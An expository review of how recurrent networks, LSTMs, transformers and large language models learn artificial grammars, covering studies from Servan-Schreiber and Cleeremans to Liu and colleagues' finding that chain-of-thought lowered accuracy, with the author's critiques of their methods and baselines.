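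Learning in these networks also looks much like counting. An n-gram model predicts the next symbol by counting which symbols followed the last n − 1 symbols earlier in the text, so a 2-gram model uses only the previous letter. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a network on the 43 strings of three to eight letters that the grammar allows, and compared its outputs at each stage with the probabilities of each letter given the last zero to six letters. Before training, overall letter frequencies matched the outputs best. After 50 and 100 passes through the strings, the network behaved most like a 2-gram model. It then came to resemble models that use the previous two, three, four and finally five letters.

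Early in training, the context units help little because the hidden patterns they copy keep changing. The network first learns which letters can follow the current one, because that relationship is stable from the start. Once the hidden pattern for the current letter has stabilized, the context units reliably indicate the previous letter, and the network can then use this information to learn how earlier letters matter.

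Given enough training, a network can use letters from quite far back in a string. One network was trained on 21 of the 43 strings, all of them at most eight letters long. After TSSXXV, it predicted P or V. After TSSSXXV, it predicted only V, because continuing with PS would make the string nine letters long. The two openings differ only by an S several letters earlier. On the 22 strings it had not seen, the network made 165 predictions, of which ten included a wrong letter and ten left out a permitted one.

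### The embedded Reber grammar

In the embedded Reber grammar, a string begins with T or P, continues with a complete string from Reber's grammar, and ends with the letter it began with. For example, if the middle is PVV, the full string is TPVVT or PPVVP. Because the same middle can follow either opening, the network can't predict the final letter from the middle or from counts of the last few letters, and has to retain the first letter until the end.

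The example grammar poses the same problem on a smaller scale. The next letter is P or X after both TPP and VPP, so training pushes the network towards the same hidden pattern for both. The difference only matters after the X, when the network must choose between S and M, and by then training may have erased it. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues studied this with the strings PSSSP and TSSST. A network with 15 hidden units learned both endings after about 10,000 passes through the two strings, though for a long stretch its error barely fell. Training time grew exponentially with the number of letters in the middle.

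Cleeremans and colleagues trained a network with 15 hidden units on 2.4 million letters from the full embedded grammar. It still predicted both endings equally, whatever the first letter. They then changed the training strings so that some paths through the middle were more common after T and others after P. With this change, the network predicted the right ending 66.9 per cent of the time and the wrong one 11.3 per cent, and otherwise gave both about the same activation. The test strings had no such bias, so the network could not have inferred the ending from the middle of the string and must have kept track of the first letter.

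The bias helps because it makes the first letter slightly useful at every step, so training preserves information about that letter. Cleeremans and colleagues argued that natural language is more like the biased version. In "the dogs that chased the cat are playful", the plural "dogs" determines the verb "are" and also affects which words are likely to come between them.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues got better results in 1991, with 75 per cent of endings correct without the bias and 100 per cent with it. Their unbiased network had more than twice as much training, on slightly shorter strings, which may partly explain the improvement. Simple recurrent networks can therefore learn the dependency, but not reliably. The embedded grammar became a standard test for new network designs.

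The most successful of these was the long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) presented. Its memory cells can hold a value over many steps, and learned gates control when a cell takes in new information and when its contents affect other units. A run counted as a success only if the network predicted every letter correctly in 256 training strings and 256 new ones. LSTM networks succeeded in 148 of 150 runs, usually after fewer than 40,000 strings. The paper reports no successes for Elman's design, citing the 1989 results, and success in half of the runs for another competitor.

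The embedded grammar is difficult mainly because the first letter is useful only at the end, and storing it can interfere with predicting the letters in between. The output gates on an LSTM network's memory cells prevent this interference, and without them the network did not learn quickly. Hochreiter did not regard the grammar as a test of long memory, since some of its strings take only nine steps. LSTM networks went on to solve other tasks with gaps of 1,000 steps. However, they failed on versions of the usual benchmark problems with continuous input until Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, added a gate that lets a cell discard its contents.

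### Networks and people on the same strings

Most of these networks trained on thousands of strings, while people in a typical experiment study about 20. Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior*, gave people and networks nearly the same amount of training. Their 56 participants each saw 480 strings from one of four grammars and judged whether each was correct or wrong. The string then turned green if they were right and red if they were not. The experimenters told participants that some strings were correct and others wrong, but did not mention rules. Unlike Reber's participants, they were trying to learn the difference and saw ungrammatical strings during training.

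Grammars A and B were finite-state, with four and five letters respectively, and their wrong strings had one letter replaced. The other two grammars had ten letters in five pairs, and the second half of each string consisted of the partners of the letters in the first half. The context-sensitive grammar keeps the partners in the same order, so if P is paired with T and N with H, it continues PPN with TTH. The biconditional grammars that people failed to learn by memorising follow the same principle. The context-free grammar reverses the order and continues PPN with HTT.

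Alamia and colleagues compared two types of network on these grammars. A feedforward network receives the whole string at once and passes it through its layers in one direction. A recurrent network reads the string letter by letter and classifies it after the last one. The researchers trained both types on 500 strings, showing each string once with its correct classification. They tried networks with 2 to 10 layers, 20 learning rates and between 1,400 and 122,000 weights. For each grammar, they selected the network of each type that came closest to people's final accuracy. They then compared each selected network's learning curve with people's by retraining the network on 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 strings and testing it each time on 200 new ones.

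They tested for differences with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the assumption of a difference and the assumption of no difference. They treated values above 3 as substantial evidence for a difference and values below 0.3 as evidence against one.

| Grammar | Participants | Feedforward network and people | Recurrent network and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-sensitive | 11 | different | no clear difference |
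| Context-free | 15 | different | no clear difference |
| A (finite-state, simpler) | 15 | different | different, but closer |
| B (finite-state, more complex) | 15 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Recurrent networks came closer to people on three grammars. On grammar B, the Bayes factor comparing people and both networks was 0.79, too close to 1 to show whether they differed by the researchers' thresholds.

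The two types of network differed mainly in how much they learned from 500 strings. Even the best feedforward networks were less accurate than people on most of the grammars. Some recurrent networks were more accurate than people on A and B, so the researchers chose less accurate ones to match human accuracy. With about 10,000 training strings, feedforward networks reached roughly 85 per cent accuracy on the finite-state grammars and recurrent networks 95 per cent, while both reached about 75 per cent on the other two. Alamia and colleagues also compared accuracy by string length, and recurrent networks again came closer to people. But they did not check, as Dienes had, whether the same individual strings were hard for people and networks, so a network could match people's accuracy while making different mistakes.

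### What the seven questions measured

After the 480 trials, participants answered seven questions meant to measure their explicit knowledge of the rules. For grammars A and B, these were multiple-choice questions about the rules, each with five options, more than one of which could be right. Alamia and colleagues calculated how many of the right options participants chose (sensitivity) and how many of the wrong ones they left out (specificity). For the other two grammars, participants had to point to the wrong letter in each of seven new strings. They rated their confidence after every answer and finally described any rules they had noticed.

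Nobody could state any of the rules of grammar A or B. People chose more of the right options for A than for B, but did not clearly differ in how many wrong ones they avoided. On each of the other two grammars, three people stated the rule, and the same people found the wrong letters. As with other direct tests, a right answer need not come from conscious knowledge. (Researchers have since given this task to pretrained language models and compared them with n-gram models, as a later section describes.)

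Alamia and colleagues drew the bolder conclusion that recurrent networks best model explicit learning and feedforward networks best model implicit learning. In simulations with ten finite-state grammars, recurrent networks always did better, but their lead shrank as the grammars became more complex. On two further grammars, designed as extreme cases, the lead was 11 percentage points for the simplest and one point for the most complex. The researchers linked recurrent networks with explicit knowledge because people also had more explicit knowledge of the simpler grammar A.

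This link seems weak to me. It relies on people's answers about only two finite-state grammars, and nobody could describe the rules of either. With the other two grammars, 20 of the 26 participants could neither state the rule nor find the wrong letters, yet recurrent networks came closer to people there too.

### Transformers that learn a grammar from the prompt

The networks described so far each learn one grammar by adjusting their weights. A language model that receives study strings in its prompt has to learn the grammar with its weights fixed. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a benchmark called RegBench to study how small models do this.

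Each RegBench problem begins with a randomly generated automaton, a diagram with 4 to 12 states and 4 to 18 symbols. Every state has one to four outgoing arrows, all equally likely. A program follows the arrows to produce 10 to 20 strings of up to 50 symbols, then joins them into a single text with a separator between strings. The model trains on many such texts, each from a different automaton, by predicting every next symbol. The test uses automata that did not occur in training, so to predict well, the model has to infer from the earlier strings in the text what can come next.

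Akyürek and colleagues compared ten types of network, including LSTMs. Transformers, the type behind most current language models, performed best. At each position, a transformer can take information directly from any earlier position through attention, so it does not have to fit everything it has read into one hidden pattern. An attention head gives every earlier position a weight and combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights. Each layer has one or more heads, and later layers use the results of earlier ones.

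With 2,500 training texts, the transformer's top prediction for the next symbol was permitted 92.6 per cent of the time. RetNet and GLA, which replace full attention with methods that need less computation, reached 80.0 and 52.6 per cent. No design did well with only one layer.

### How an n-gram head works

To find out how the transformers did it, Akyürek and colleagues plotted the attention weights of a model with eight layers and one head in each. They found what they call n-gram heads. Suppose the prompt contains the six study strings and then the beginning of a new one:

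TXS TPXS TPPPXS VXM VPXM VPPPXM TPPX

The model has to predict what follows the final X. The heads that matter would work as follows:

1. In the second layer, the head at each position attends to the position just before it and copies its letter. The S of TPXS is now marked as coming after X, and the final X as coming after P.
2. In the third layer, the head again attends to the position just before. That position already carries a mark for its own predecessor, so each position now has information about the two letters before it. The S of TPXS is marked as coming after PX.
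3. In the fifth layer, the head at the final X looks for earlier positions that come after the same two letters the prompt has just ended with, PX. It finds four: the S in TPXS and TPPPXS, and the M in VPXM and VPPPXM.
4. If the head attends to all four equally and the model copies the letters it finds there, S and M each get a probability of one half.

Earlier researchers had found attention heads in language models, called induction heads, that match a single preceding symbol. N-gram heads match two or more. The result is the same as if the model had counted what followed PX, although no part of the model keeps a tally. This takes at least two layers, because one has to mark the positions before another can search for the marks.

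Akyürek and colleagues looked for other evidence that the model uses these counts for its predictions, because the attention pattern alone does not prove it. They trained small networks, called probes, to read from a model's hidden activations how often a symbol had followed the last one or two symbols. The probes did this more accurately for transformers than for the other designs. The researchers also built n-gram heads, with fixed attention to matching places, into RetNet and GLA. Heads that match one, two and three symbols raised RetNet from 80.0 to 94 per cent and GLA from 52.6 to 94.6. Adding these heads was enough to close the gap with the transformer, which suggests that the gap was largely due to their absence.

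Other changes may also help forms of attention that need less computation match standard attention. Lu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroS*, attribute part of their weakness to a roughly uniform weight that every earlier position receives. This would presumably make it harder for a head to focus on the few positions that match. With the uniform part removed, their design equals or beats standard attention on various sequence benchmarks.

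### Counting compared with tracking the state

A learner that has worked out the diagram of the example grammar would track the state through TPPX to state 3, from which only S is possible. It would therefore predict S rather than divide its prediction between S and M. Looking back further doesn't help an n-gram model, because PPX occurs once before S and once before M in the study strings, and TPPX does not occur in them at all.

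Predicting S would still not prove that a model tracks states. A transformer can attend to any earlier position, so it could predict the last letter of each string from the first and ignore the letters in between. In this grammar, that would always give the right ending.

Akyürek and colleagues compared the models' predictions with those of several other predictors, using the total variation distance. For two sets of probabilities p and q over the next symbol x, it is

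d = ½ Σₓ |p(x) − q(x)|

The distance is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no symbol in common. After TPPX, the 3-gram model gives S and M 0.5 each, while the grammar gives S a probability of 1, so the distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The researchers averaged this over positions and found the following distances for a transformer with 12 layers:

| Compared with | Distance |
|---|---|
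| Small network that combines n-gram frequencies | 0.16 |
| 3-gram model | 0.21 |
| Baum–Welch algorithm | 0.31 |
| True grammar | 0.36 |

The transformer's predictions were closer to those of a 3-gram model than to the true probabilities or to the predictions of the Baum–Welch algorithm, which estimates the automaton from the strings. The closest match was a small network that receives only the 1-gram, 2-gram and 3-gram frequencies of the next symbol and learns how much weight to give each. A transformer with only two layers was closer to a 2-gram model (0.20) than to a 3-gram model (0.25).

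The distance of 0.36 from the true grammar is weaker evidence than it looks because these comparisons cover only the first 100 symbols of each text, when the model has seen few strings and even an ideal learner would not yet know the automaton. Over the whole test set, a transformer with the same amount of training was 0.20 from the true grammar. The comparison with Baum–Welch is fairer because it and the model use the same strings, but Baum–Welch is only one way to infer states and may not work well with so little data.

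An average can also hide errors at the positions where tracking the state matters. Suppose every choice in the example grammar is equally likely, and a 3-gram model trained on the six study strings predicts TPPXS one letter at a time, including the end of the string. Its distance from the truth is 1/6 after the T, because two of the three study strings that start with T continue with P. The distance is 1/2 after the X and zero at the other four positions. The average is only 0.11, although the model predicts the last letter poorly.

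RegBench probably contains few such positions. An average automaton has about 20 arrows and 11 symbols, so each symbol appears on about two arrows, as in Reber's grammar, and the last two symbols will often identify the state. This may also explain why probes predicted whether two positions shared a state more accurately from a transformer's activations than from those of other designs. The transformer might track states to some extent, or the probes might infer the state from the recent symbols. The attention heads did not seem to favour positions with the same state. The evidence supports counting with some learned adjustments, at least for small transformers trained on this task. It does not show what much larger models do after training on ordinary text.

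### Small GPT models and people learning a new language

The recurrent networks of 1989 learned by predicting the next letter, and those of Alamia and colleagues learned from feedback on whether strings were correct. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, compared these two ways of learning in otherwise identical transformers, and compared the transformers with people. The researchers taught 102 adults Brocanto2, an artificial language with a small vocabulary and sentences about a board game. Over seven days, participants judged whether sentences were grammatical and received feedback after each answer. The researchers scanned the participants' brains on the first day.

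The models were GPT-style transformers with only two layers. One was trained to predict the next word or other element of a sentence, one to classify sentences as grammatical or not, and one to do both. The classifying model reached 100 per cent on the grammaticality test and the combined model 97 per cent, while people peaked at 79 per cent on the seventh day. Of the sentences the prediction model generated, 91 per cent met the researchers' criterion of being new and grammatical. The models could go through the training material up to 200 times, so these scores do not show that they learn faster than people.

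Yang and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity with people's brain activity. They tested whether pairs of sentences that produced more different activations in a model also produced more different brain responses. The prediction model explained the largest share of the brain data that no other model could account for, even though people were learning from feedback. The result was stable when they trained the model ten times from different random starting weights. The maps of matching brain areas had an average correlation of 0.87 across these runs, compared with 0.11 for the classifying model.

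A fourth model learned the same classification from rewards. It averaged 96 per cent over ten runs, but its activity did not reliably match people's brain activity anywhere. A model can therefore classify well without representing the sentences as people do. The prediction model's match is also limited, because the brain data come only from the first day, when participants had just begun to learn. People's pattern of judgements over the whole week was more similar to that of the fully trained classifying model than to that of the fully trained prediction model.

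The classifying model also seemed more useful for predicting which people would do well. Yang and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's early answers and used it to predict how well that person would judge new sentences on the seventh day. The predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.27. Adding brain activity related to the classifying model raised the correlation to 0.43, while adding brain activity related to the prediction model did not significantly improve it. But when they used a simpler statistical method and tested it on people whose data had not been used to fit it, the two kinds of brain activity predicted scores about equally well, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.26. The classifying model's advantage may depend on the method of analysis.

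## Language models classifying strings with and without reasoning first

The small transformers in the RegBench experiments were trained only on strings generated by automata. Large language models are trained on ordinary text and can write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can give the same model the same question with and without reasoning. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) did this with 100 artificial grammars in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* and found that most models classified strings less accurately when they reasoned first.

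Liu and colleagues looked for tasks on which chain-of-thought does harm. Earlier work had shown that it helps with mathematics and symbolic reasoning, but nobody had found a pattern in the cases where it fails. The team chose six tasks from psychology in which people do worse if they deliberate or put their thoughts into words. They predicted that chain-of-thought would hurt models on three of these, because the cause of the human failure seemed to apply to models too. One of the three was artificial grammar learning, and the others were recognising faces and learning categories that have exceptions. Chain-of-thought made models worse at both of these other tasks.

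### The grammars and the two prompts

Every grammar had a start state, an end state and four states in between. Five arrows were always present. A program randomly chose which to add from 11 further arrows between the middle states and a possible loop on each of those states, and it gave every arrow a random capital letter. Liu and colleagues kept only grammars that could produce at least 37 different strings of up to eight letters.

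They drew 37 strings from each grammar and used 15 as study strings and 22 as grammatical test items. They made the 22 ungrammatical items by replacing one letter, at a random position in a grammatical string, with another of the grammar's letters, and made sure that the grammar could not produce the result. With 44 test items for each of 100 grammars, they had 4,400 questions.

Each question went to the model separately, together with the 15 study strings. The prompt begins "Consider the following letter strings" and lists them. It then states that a certain set of rules generated these strings, and asks: "Does the following string also follow the same set of rules?" After the test item comes one last line, which is the only difference in wording between the two conditions:

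- Direct answering: "Please ONLY answer 'Yes' or 'No'."
- Chain-of-thought: "Please reason about your answer before answering 'Yes' or 'No'."

Liu and colleagues also limited replies to 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) for direct answering and 1,000 for chain-of-thought. They call direct answering "zero-shot", which normally means that the prompt contains no examples, but their prompts contain 15.

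### What the models scored

The table gives the percentages of correct answers, all from 2024. The last two rows are for a subset of 440 questions, which Liu and colleagues used to test o1-preview, an OpenAI model that always reasons before it answers.

| Model | Direct answering | Chain-of-thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 | −23.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 | −8.0 |
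| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 61.95 | −6.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 | +1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9 | 57.1 | −8.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5 | 58.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7 | 57.9 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 51.5 | −2.0 |
| GPT-4o, subset | 94.0 | 62.5 | −31.5 |
| o1-preview, subset | – | 57.7 | – |

Seven of the eight models that answered all 4,400 questions did worse with chain-of-thought. The drop was very large for GPT-4o, the only model that was good at the task without it. The other seven lost about four points on average, and three of them lost around two. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly consistent, but its size depends heavily on GPT-4o.

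Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the exception, and its score may well have risen slightly with reasoning. Liu and colleagues give a p-value of 0.969 for the comparison, which indicates that they tested only for a decrease. A test for an increase would have given about 0.03. They also note that Claude 3.5 Sonnet with chain-of-thought scored lower than Claude 3 Opus without it, but comparing two different models doesn't show whether reasoning hurt either one.

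The same problem affects the study's most widely quoted number, a drop of 36.3 percentage points from GPT-4o answering directly (94.0 per cent) to o1-preview (57.7 per cent). The two models differ in other ways besides reasoning, and no one could measure how o1-preview does without it. With chain-of-thought, GPT-4o scored 62.5 per cent on the same questions, about five points above o1-preview. The drop of 31.5 points within GPT-4o is the better estimate of what reasoning did on this subset.

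That drop is still larger than the 23.1 points on the full set, mostly because GPT-4o did unusually well on the subset when it answered directly. The subset seems to consist of all 44 questions from each of ten grammars. If those ten grammars happened to be easy, GPT-4o's score on the whole subset would be higher than usual. Results for the subset are therefore not interchangeable with results for the full set.

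The table also doesn't separate wrong rejections of grammatical strings from wrong acceptances of ungrammatical ones. A model could score 64 per cent by making both mistakes equally often or by rejecting nearly everything. Separate figures would show whether GPT-4o's mistakes were mostly wrong rejections, as would be expected if it found faults that weren't there.

### Variations on the experiment

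In later experiments, Liu and colleagues checked whether the drop depended on details of the set-up. They made the grammars smaller by merging states, with these results:

| States in the grammar | Direct answering | Chain-of-thought | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (the main experiment, GPT-4o) | 87.5 | 64.4 | 23.1 |
| 5 | 88.6 | 76.6 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 83.7 | 66.5 | 17.2 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A grammar with three states has only one state between the start and the end, so a typical rule would be T, any number of Ps, then S. This is hard to get wrong with or without reasoning. Reasoning lowered scores with both four and five states, so the effect isn't limited to one size of grammar. Smaller grammars weren't always easier, since models did worse with four states than with five, with or without reasoning.

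Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each next token, made almost no difference. The main experiment used a temperature of zero for every model except o1-preview, which allowed only 1.0. When Liu and colleagues ran all 4,400 questions on GPT-4o at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, it scored 88.3 and 87.8 per cent with direct answering, and 63.6 per cent both times with chain-of-thought.

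They also tried a more elaborate method, tree-of-thought, on the subset. GPT-4o wrote five different lines of reasoning about whether a string followed the rules, and five votes decided which was best. GPT-4o scored 64.55 per cent this way, two points higher than with ordinary chain-of-thought and almost 30 points lower than with direct answering.

Finally, Liu and colleagues advised GPT-4o to find the letter pairs in the strings and use them to classify the new one, which they considered a good method for strings of this kind. It scored 68.43 per cent. They compare this with 64.40 per cent for ordinary chain-of-thought and 87.50 per cent for direct answering, and conclude that the advice helped but did not close the gap. However, they tested the advice on the subset, while the other two figures are for the full set. On the subset, ordinary chain-of-thought scored 62.52 per cent and direct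 answering scored 94.00 per cent. Their conclusion still holds with these figures, but the gain from the advice is about six points instead of four, and the remaining gap is nearly 26 points instead of 19.

### A wrong answer in detail

Liu and colleagues print one complete example of GPT-4o going wrong. The study strings were:

- seven letters: FDMQUQC, FDQMUMR, DZGBDMR, DGUMQQR, DGUMUMR, FDMUXDC
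- six letters: DGUMQR, FDQXDC, FDMQQR, DGQQUC, FDMUMR
- five letters: FDXDC, DGBDC, DGQQR, DZZGR

(The prompt listed them in mixed order.) The test item was DGBDQC, which is grammatical.

GPT-4o began by stating that all 15 strings have seven letters, though only six do. It then listed the letters that can appear in each position, noted that some letters repeat and some pairs recur, and listed all the letters in use. For DGBDQC, it first noted that the string has only six letters. It then called each letter valid in turn, but returned to the missing seventh letter and answered "No".

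The false statement about length decided the answer, since DGBDQC had passed every other check. Five of the study strings have the length that GPT-4o objected to. Its list of letters by position was also wrong. For third place, it listed M, Q, G, X and Z but omitted U and B, although B is the third letter of DGBDC. This error did not affect the answer, because GPT-4o contradicted its own list and called the B in third place of DGBDQC valid.

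Comparing the string's letter pairs and its first and last letters with the study strings would have been a better check, and an easy one. DGBDQC consists of the pairs DG, GB, BD, DQ and QC, and all five occur in the study strings: DG six times, GB, BD and DQ twice each, and QC once. Some study strings also begin with D and end with C, so neither the pairs nor the ends give a reason to reject DGBDQC.

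This example shows that a model can describe the study strings incorrectly even when all of them are in its prompt, and that its final answer can follow the incorrect description. Liu and colleagues chose the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common false claims about length are among GPT-4o's wrong answers.

### How far letter pairs would go

Random one-letter changes like those in this experiment usually create unfamiliar letter pairs, so a learner might do well by checking pairs and ignoring everything else. The printed example allows an estimate of how well. The following diagram has the form that Liu and colleagues used, and produces all 15 study strings as well as DGBDQC:

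| State | Arrows that leave it |
|---|---|
| start | F to a, D to b |
| a | D to c |
| b | Z back to b, G to d |
| c | Q back to c, M to d, X to a, C to the end |
| d | Q back to d, U to c, B to a, R to the end |

It is a reconstruction from the strings, and the actual grammar might have a further arrow that none of them happens to use.

The 15 study strings contain 92 letters, and each could be replaced by ten other letters, giving 920 possible one-letter changes. Under this diagram, every one of them makes the string ungrammatical. Of these changes, 794 create a letter pair that does not occur in any study string. Another 76 contain only familiar pairs but make the string begin or end with a letter that no study string begins or ends with. Someone who checked both the pairs and the first and last letters would miss only the remaining 50.

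Such a person would also have to accept the grammatical items. Besides the study strings, the diagram produces 108 strings of five to seven letters, and 97 of them contain only familiar pairs. The other 11 contain MB or QB, which the grammar allows but the study strings lack.

If all these strings are equally likely to appear in the test, a program that accepts any string containing only known pairs would correctly classify about 90 per cent of grammatical items and 86 per cent of ungrammatical ones, or 88 per cent overall. Checking the first and last letters as well would raise the overall figure to about 92 per cent. GPT-4o averaged 87.5 per cent when answering directly. The estimate covers only one grammar out of 100, so its closeness to GPT-4o's average is probably a coincidence. But a method that doesn't use the grammar's states could clearly achieve a score like GPT-4o's.

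Pairs work so well here because the program drew letters from the whole alphabet, so most letters belong to a single arrow. In the diagram above, only D and Q appear twice. A letter that belongs to a single arrow identifies the current state and therefore what can come next. The grammar that Cleeremans and colleagues used for their networks was harder in this respect because every letter appeared on two arrows.

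A few of the 920 changes can't be detected from letter pairs alone. Replacing the last letter of DGBDQC with R gives DGBDQR, which the diagram does not allow, because the Q after D leads back to state c and only state d has an arrow labeled R. Every pair in DGBDQR is familiar, and QR is more common in the study strings than QC. Letter triples don't help, because DQC and DQR are both new. The ungrammatical string also has the higher chunk strength (2.11 against 1.78). A test made up of strings matched in this way could show whether a model tracks the states. A check of letter pairs and string ends misses only about one in twenty random one-letter changes, too few to affect the overall score much.

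Liu and colleagues do not report how a program that counts letter pairs would score on their questions. Without that baseline, GPT-4o's score of 87.5 per cent is no evidence that it learned anything about the grammars beyond which letters follow which. The other models scored between 54 and 71 per cent, which suggests that they did not fully use even the letter pairs.

GPT-4o answered the same questions much better without reasoning than with it, whatever knowledge it relied on, so the missing baseline does not undermine the main finding. But it does weaken one of Liu and colleagues' reasons for expecting the drop, that language is poorly suited to describing complex finite-state grammars. A learner could probably classify about 88 per cent of these items correctly without describing the grammar, by following a short instruction in plain English, "Reject any string that contains a new pair".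 GPT-4o scored 68 per cent when the prompt advised it to use pairs, so it either did not use a rule this simple or made mistakes in applying it.

### Differences from the experiment with people

Liu and colleagues based their grammars and number of items on the experiment in Fallshore and Schooler (1993), *Post-encoding Verbalization Impairs Transfer on Artificial Grammar Tasks*, but their procedure follows it less closely.

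The most important difference between people and models is that a model still has the study strings in its prompt while it reasons. It could in principle check whether any of them contains the letter pair DQ, whereas a person in the standard experiment has to rely on memory. Talking about the strings might damage or crowd out that memory, but a model's reasoning does not change the text of its prompt.

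Liu and colleagues use this same difference to explain why chain-of-thought mostly helped on another of their six tasks, choosing the best of four apartments. People saw each statement about the apartments for four seconds, while the models could reread all of them. The models could also reread the study strings, so by that argument one might have expected reasoning to help with artificial grammars too. It did not, which is more surprising than it seems from the comparison with people.

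The models also had no other task that could have hidden the purpose of the experiment. As in the standard procedure, the sentence about rules comes after the study strings. But a model writes nothing until it has read the whole prompt, including the question, so it has no separate period of learning for some other reason. In a pilot, Liu and colleagues told models to memorise the strings, as people are told to do, and got very similar results. Telling a model to memorise the strings does not make its learning incidental if the question follows immediately.

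People judge dozens of strings one after another, and their earlier judgements can influence later ones. They may become familiar with a pair of letters because it recurs in the test, or settle on a rule halfway through. The models judged each string without access to the earlier test items, which makes their answers easier to interpret but also means they could not improve with practice.

The timing of the reasoning also differed. The models reasoned about each test string in the original letters, while Fallshore and Schooler's participants verbalised before a test in new letters. Asking people to reason aloud before each judgement, with the study strings still visible, would match the models' task more closely. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence that deliberate analysis hurts people on ordinary finite-state strings is mixed. The human findings led them to a task on which models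 do worse with reasoning, but those findings are not good evidence that people and models fail for the same reason.

### Later models

All the scores above come from models that were current in 2024. No one appears to have published a rerun of this experiment on the models of 2026, so it seems to be unknown whether newer models show the same drop. Researchers still rely on the result. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, cites it as a reason to expect that reasoning might change how models do on tests of implicit bias.

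*Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) has the closest comparison on artificial grammars. It tested GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini on the finite-state grammars that Alamia and colleagues had used with people. After the learning phase, GPT-4o answered questions about the rules slightly better than o3-mini, but the difference was not significant. As with o1-preview, this compares two models rather than one model with and without reasoning.

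More recently, *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on operations on individual characters, and ran some of the models with their built-in reasoning both on and off. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy fell from 0.899 without reasoning to 0.819 with it. For Gemma4-31B, reasoning made practically no difference on four tasks it could already do almost perfectly. So in October 2026, reasoning could still lower accuracy on letter strings, at least for one model of moderate size. However, these tasks don't require a model to work out a hidden grammar from examples, so the results can't replace a rerun of the artificial grammar experiment.

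A rerun would also be harder now. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) report in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. An experimenter can ask such a model for the answer alone, but models often reason anyway. Ariel and colleagues asked 29 models with downloadable weights to give only the final answer to questions in mathematics, logic and language. Between 32 and 43 per cent of the replies, depending on the set of questions, were longer than 16 tokens, and many of these contained reasoning.

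To prevent this, they wrote the beginning of the answer into the model's reply and cut the reply off after at most 16 more tokens. They ran Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode switched off. On competition mathematics, its chain-of-thought answers scored 2.7 points higher than answers they had merely asked for, and 16.0 points higher than answers they had forced in this way.

In mathematics, unrequested reasoning raises a model's score on direct answers and makes chain-of-thought look less useful than it is. If reasoning still lowers accuracy on artificial grammars, unrequested reasoning would lower the direct score there, and the drop from chain-of-thought would look smaller than it is or disappear. An experimenter who found no drop in a 2026 model would first have to check that the model gave its direct answers without reasoning.

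This problem mostly doesn't affect the 2024 scores, because the 10-token limit left no room for reasoning. A model that began with an explanation despite the instruction would have run out of tokens before reaching "Yes" or "No". If Liu and colleagues counted such replies as wrong, they would have underestimated how well the model can answer directly, and the true drop would be larger than they reported. A rerun could keep the same limit for models that can still answer without reasoning, and write the start of the reply where developers allow it. It could also include a program that checks letter pairs, and report grammatical and ungrammatical items separately.

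## Language models compared with n-gram counts and with human learning curves

GPT-4o's score of 87.5 per cent on random grammars is hard to interpret because nobody ran a letter-counting program on the same questions. Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) made that comparison on a simpler kind of language in *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*. The language models they tested, including GPT-5, did worse than programs that only look up what followed the most recent symbols when they appeared earlier.

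### Two tasks with three-state automata

The languages in this study use only the letters a, b and c. Each language's hidden rule is a three-state automaton. Unlike the example grammar, it has an arrow for each letter at every state, so any string has a path through it. A string belongs to the language if its path ends in an accepting state. A program chose the arrows and the accepting states at random, so that the test would not favour languages the models might know from their training data.

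One of these automata adds up the letters in a string, counting a as 0, b as 1 and c as 2, and accepts the string if the total is divisible by three. Its three states stand for the remainders 0, 1 and 2.

In the completion task, a model receives 30 accepted strings of ten letters each, followed by the first five letters of a new string. It must add one to five letters to make a string the automaton accepts. For example, the arithmetic automaton accepts a string if its total is a multiple of three. If the new string begins with caacb, the total so far is 5. Adding b brings it to 6, so b is a correct answer. Any other ending of up to five letters that brings the total to a multiple of three is also correct.

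In the label task, a model sees a single sequence of 30 letters. After each letter stands a 1 if the automaton accepts the string up to that point, and a 0 if it does not. The last label is missing, and the model has to supply it. A short version for the same automaton is

b 0 b 0 b 1 c 0 b ?

The running totals are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, so the answer is 1. The previous label and the current letter are not enough to determine this. Earlier in the sequence, a b follows a label of 0 twice, and the b is labelled 0 in one case and 1 in the other. A label of 0 covers two states (remainders 1 and 2), and a learner has to look further back to tell them apart.

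### Scores beside the counting programs

If the n-gram programs find no earlier match for the most recent symbols, they try again with one symbol fewer. A 5-gram program that had to complete TPPX using the six study strings would find no match, fall back on PPX, and then have to choose arbitrarily between S and M.

Gupta and colleagues added other baselines. One program ignores the opening letters and gives an ending that is common among the 30 examples. Another tries every three-state automaton, keeps those that fit the examples, and answers by a vote among them. The table gives percentages of correct answers. For the four named models, it shows the score from the better of two prompts, one that asked for the answer at once and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning first.

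| Predictor | Completion | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| 6-gram | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| 5-gram | 91.2 | 93.4 |
| 4-gram | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| 3-gram | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| 2-gram | 83.3 | 74.5 |
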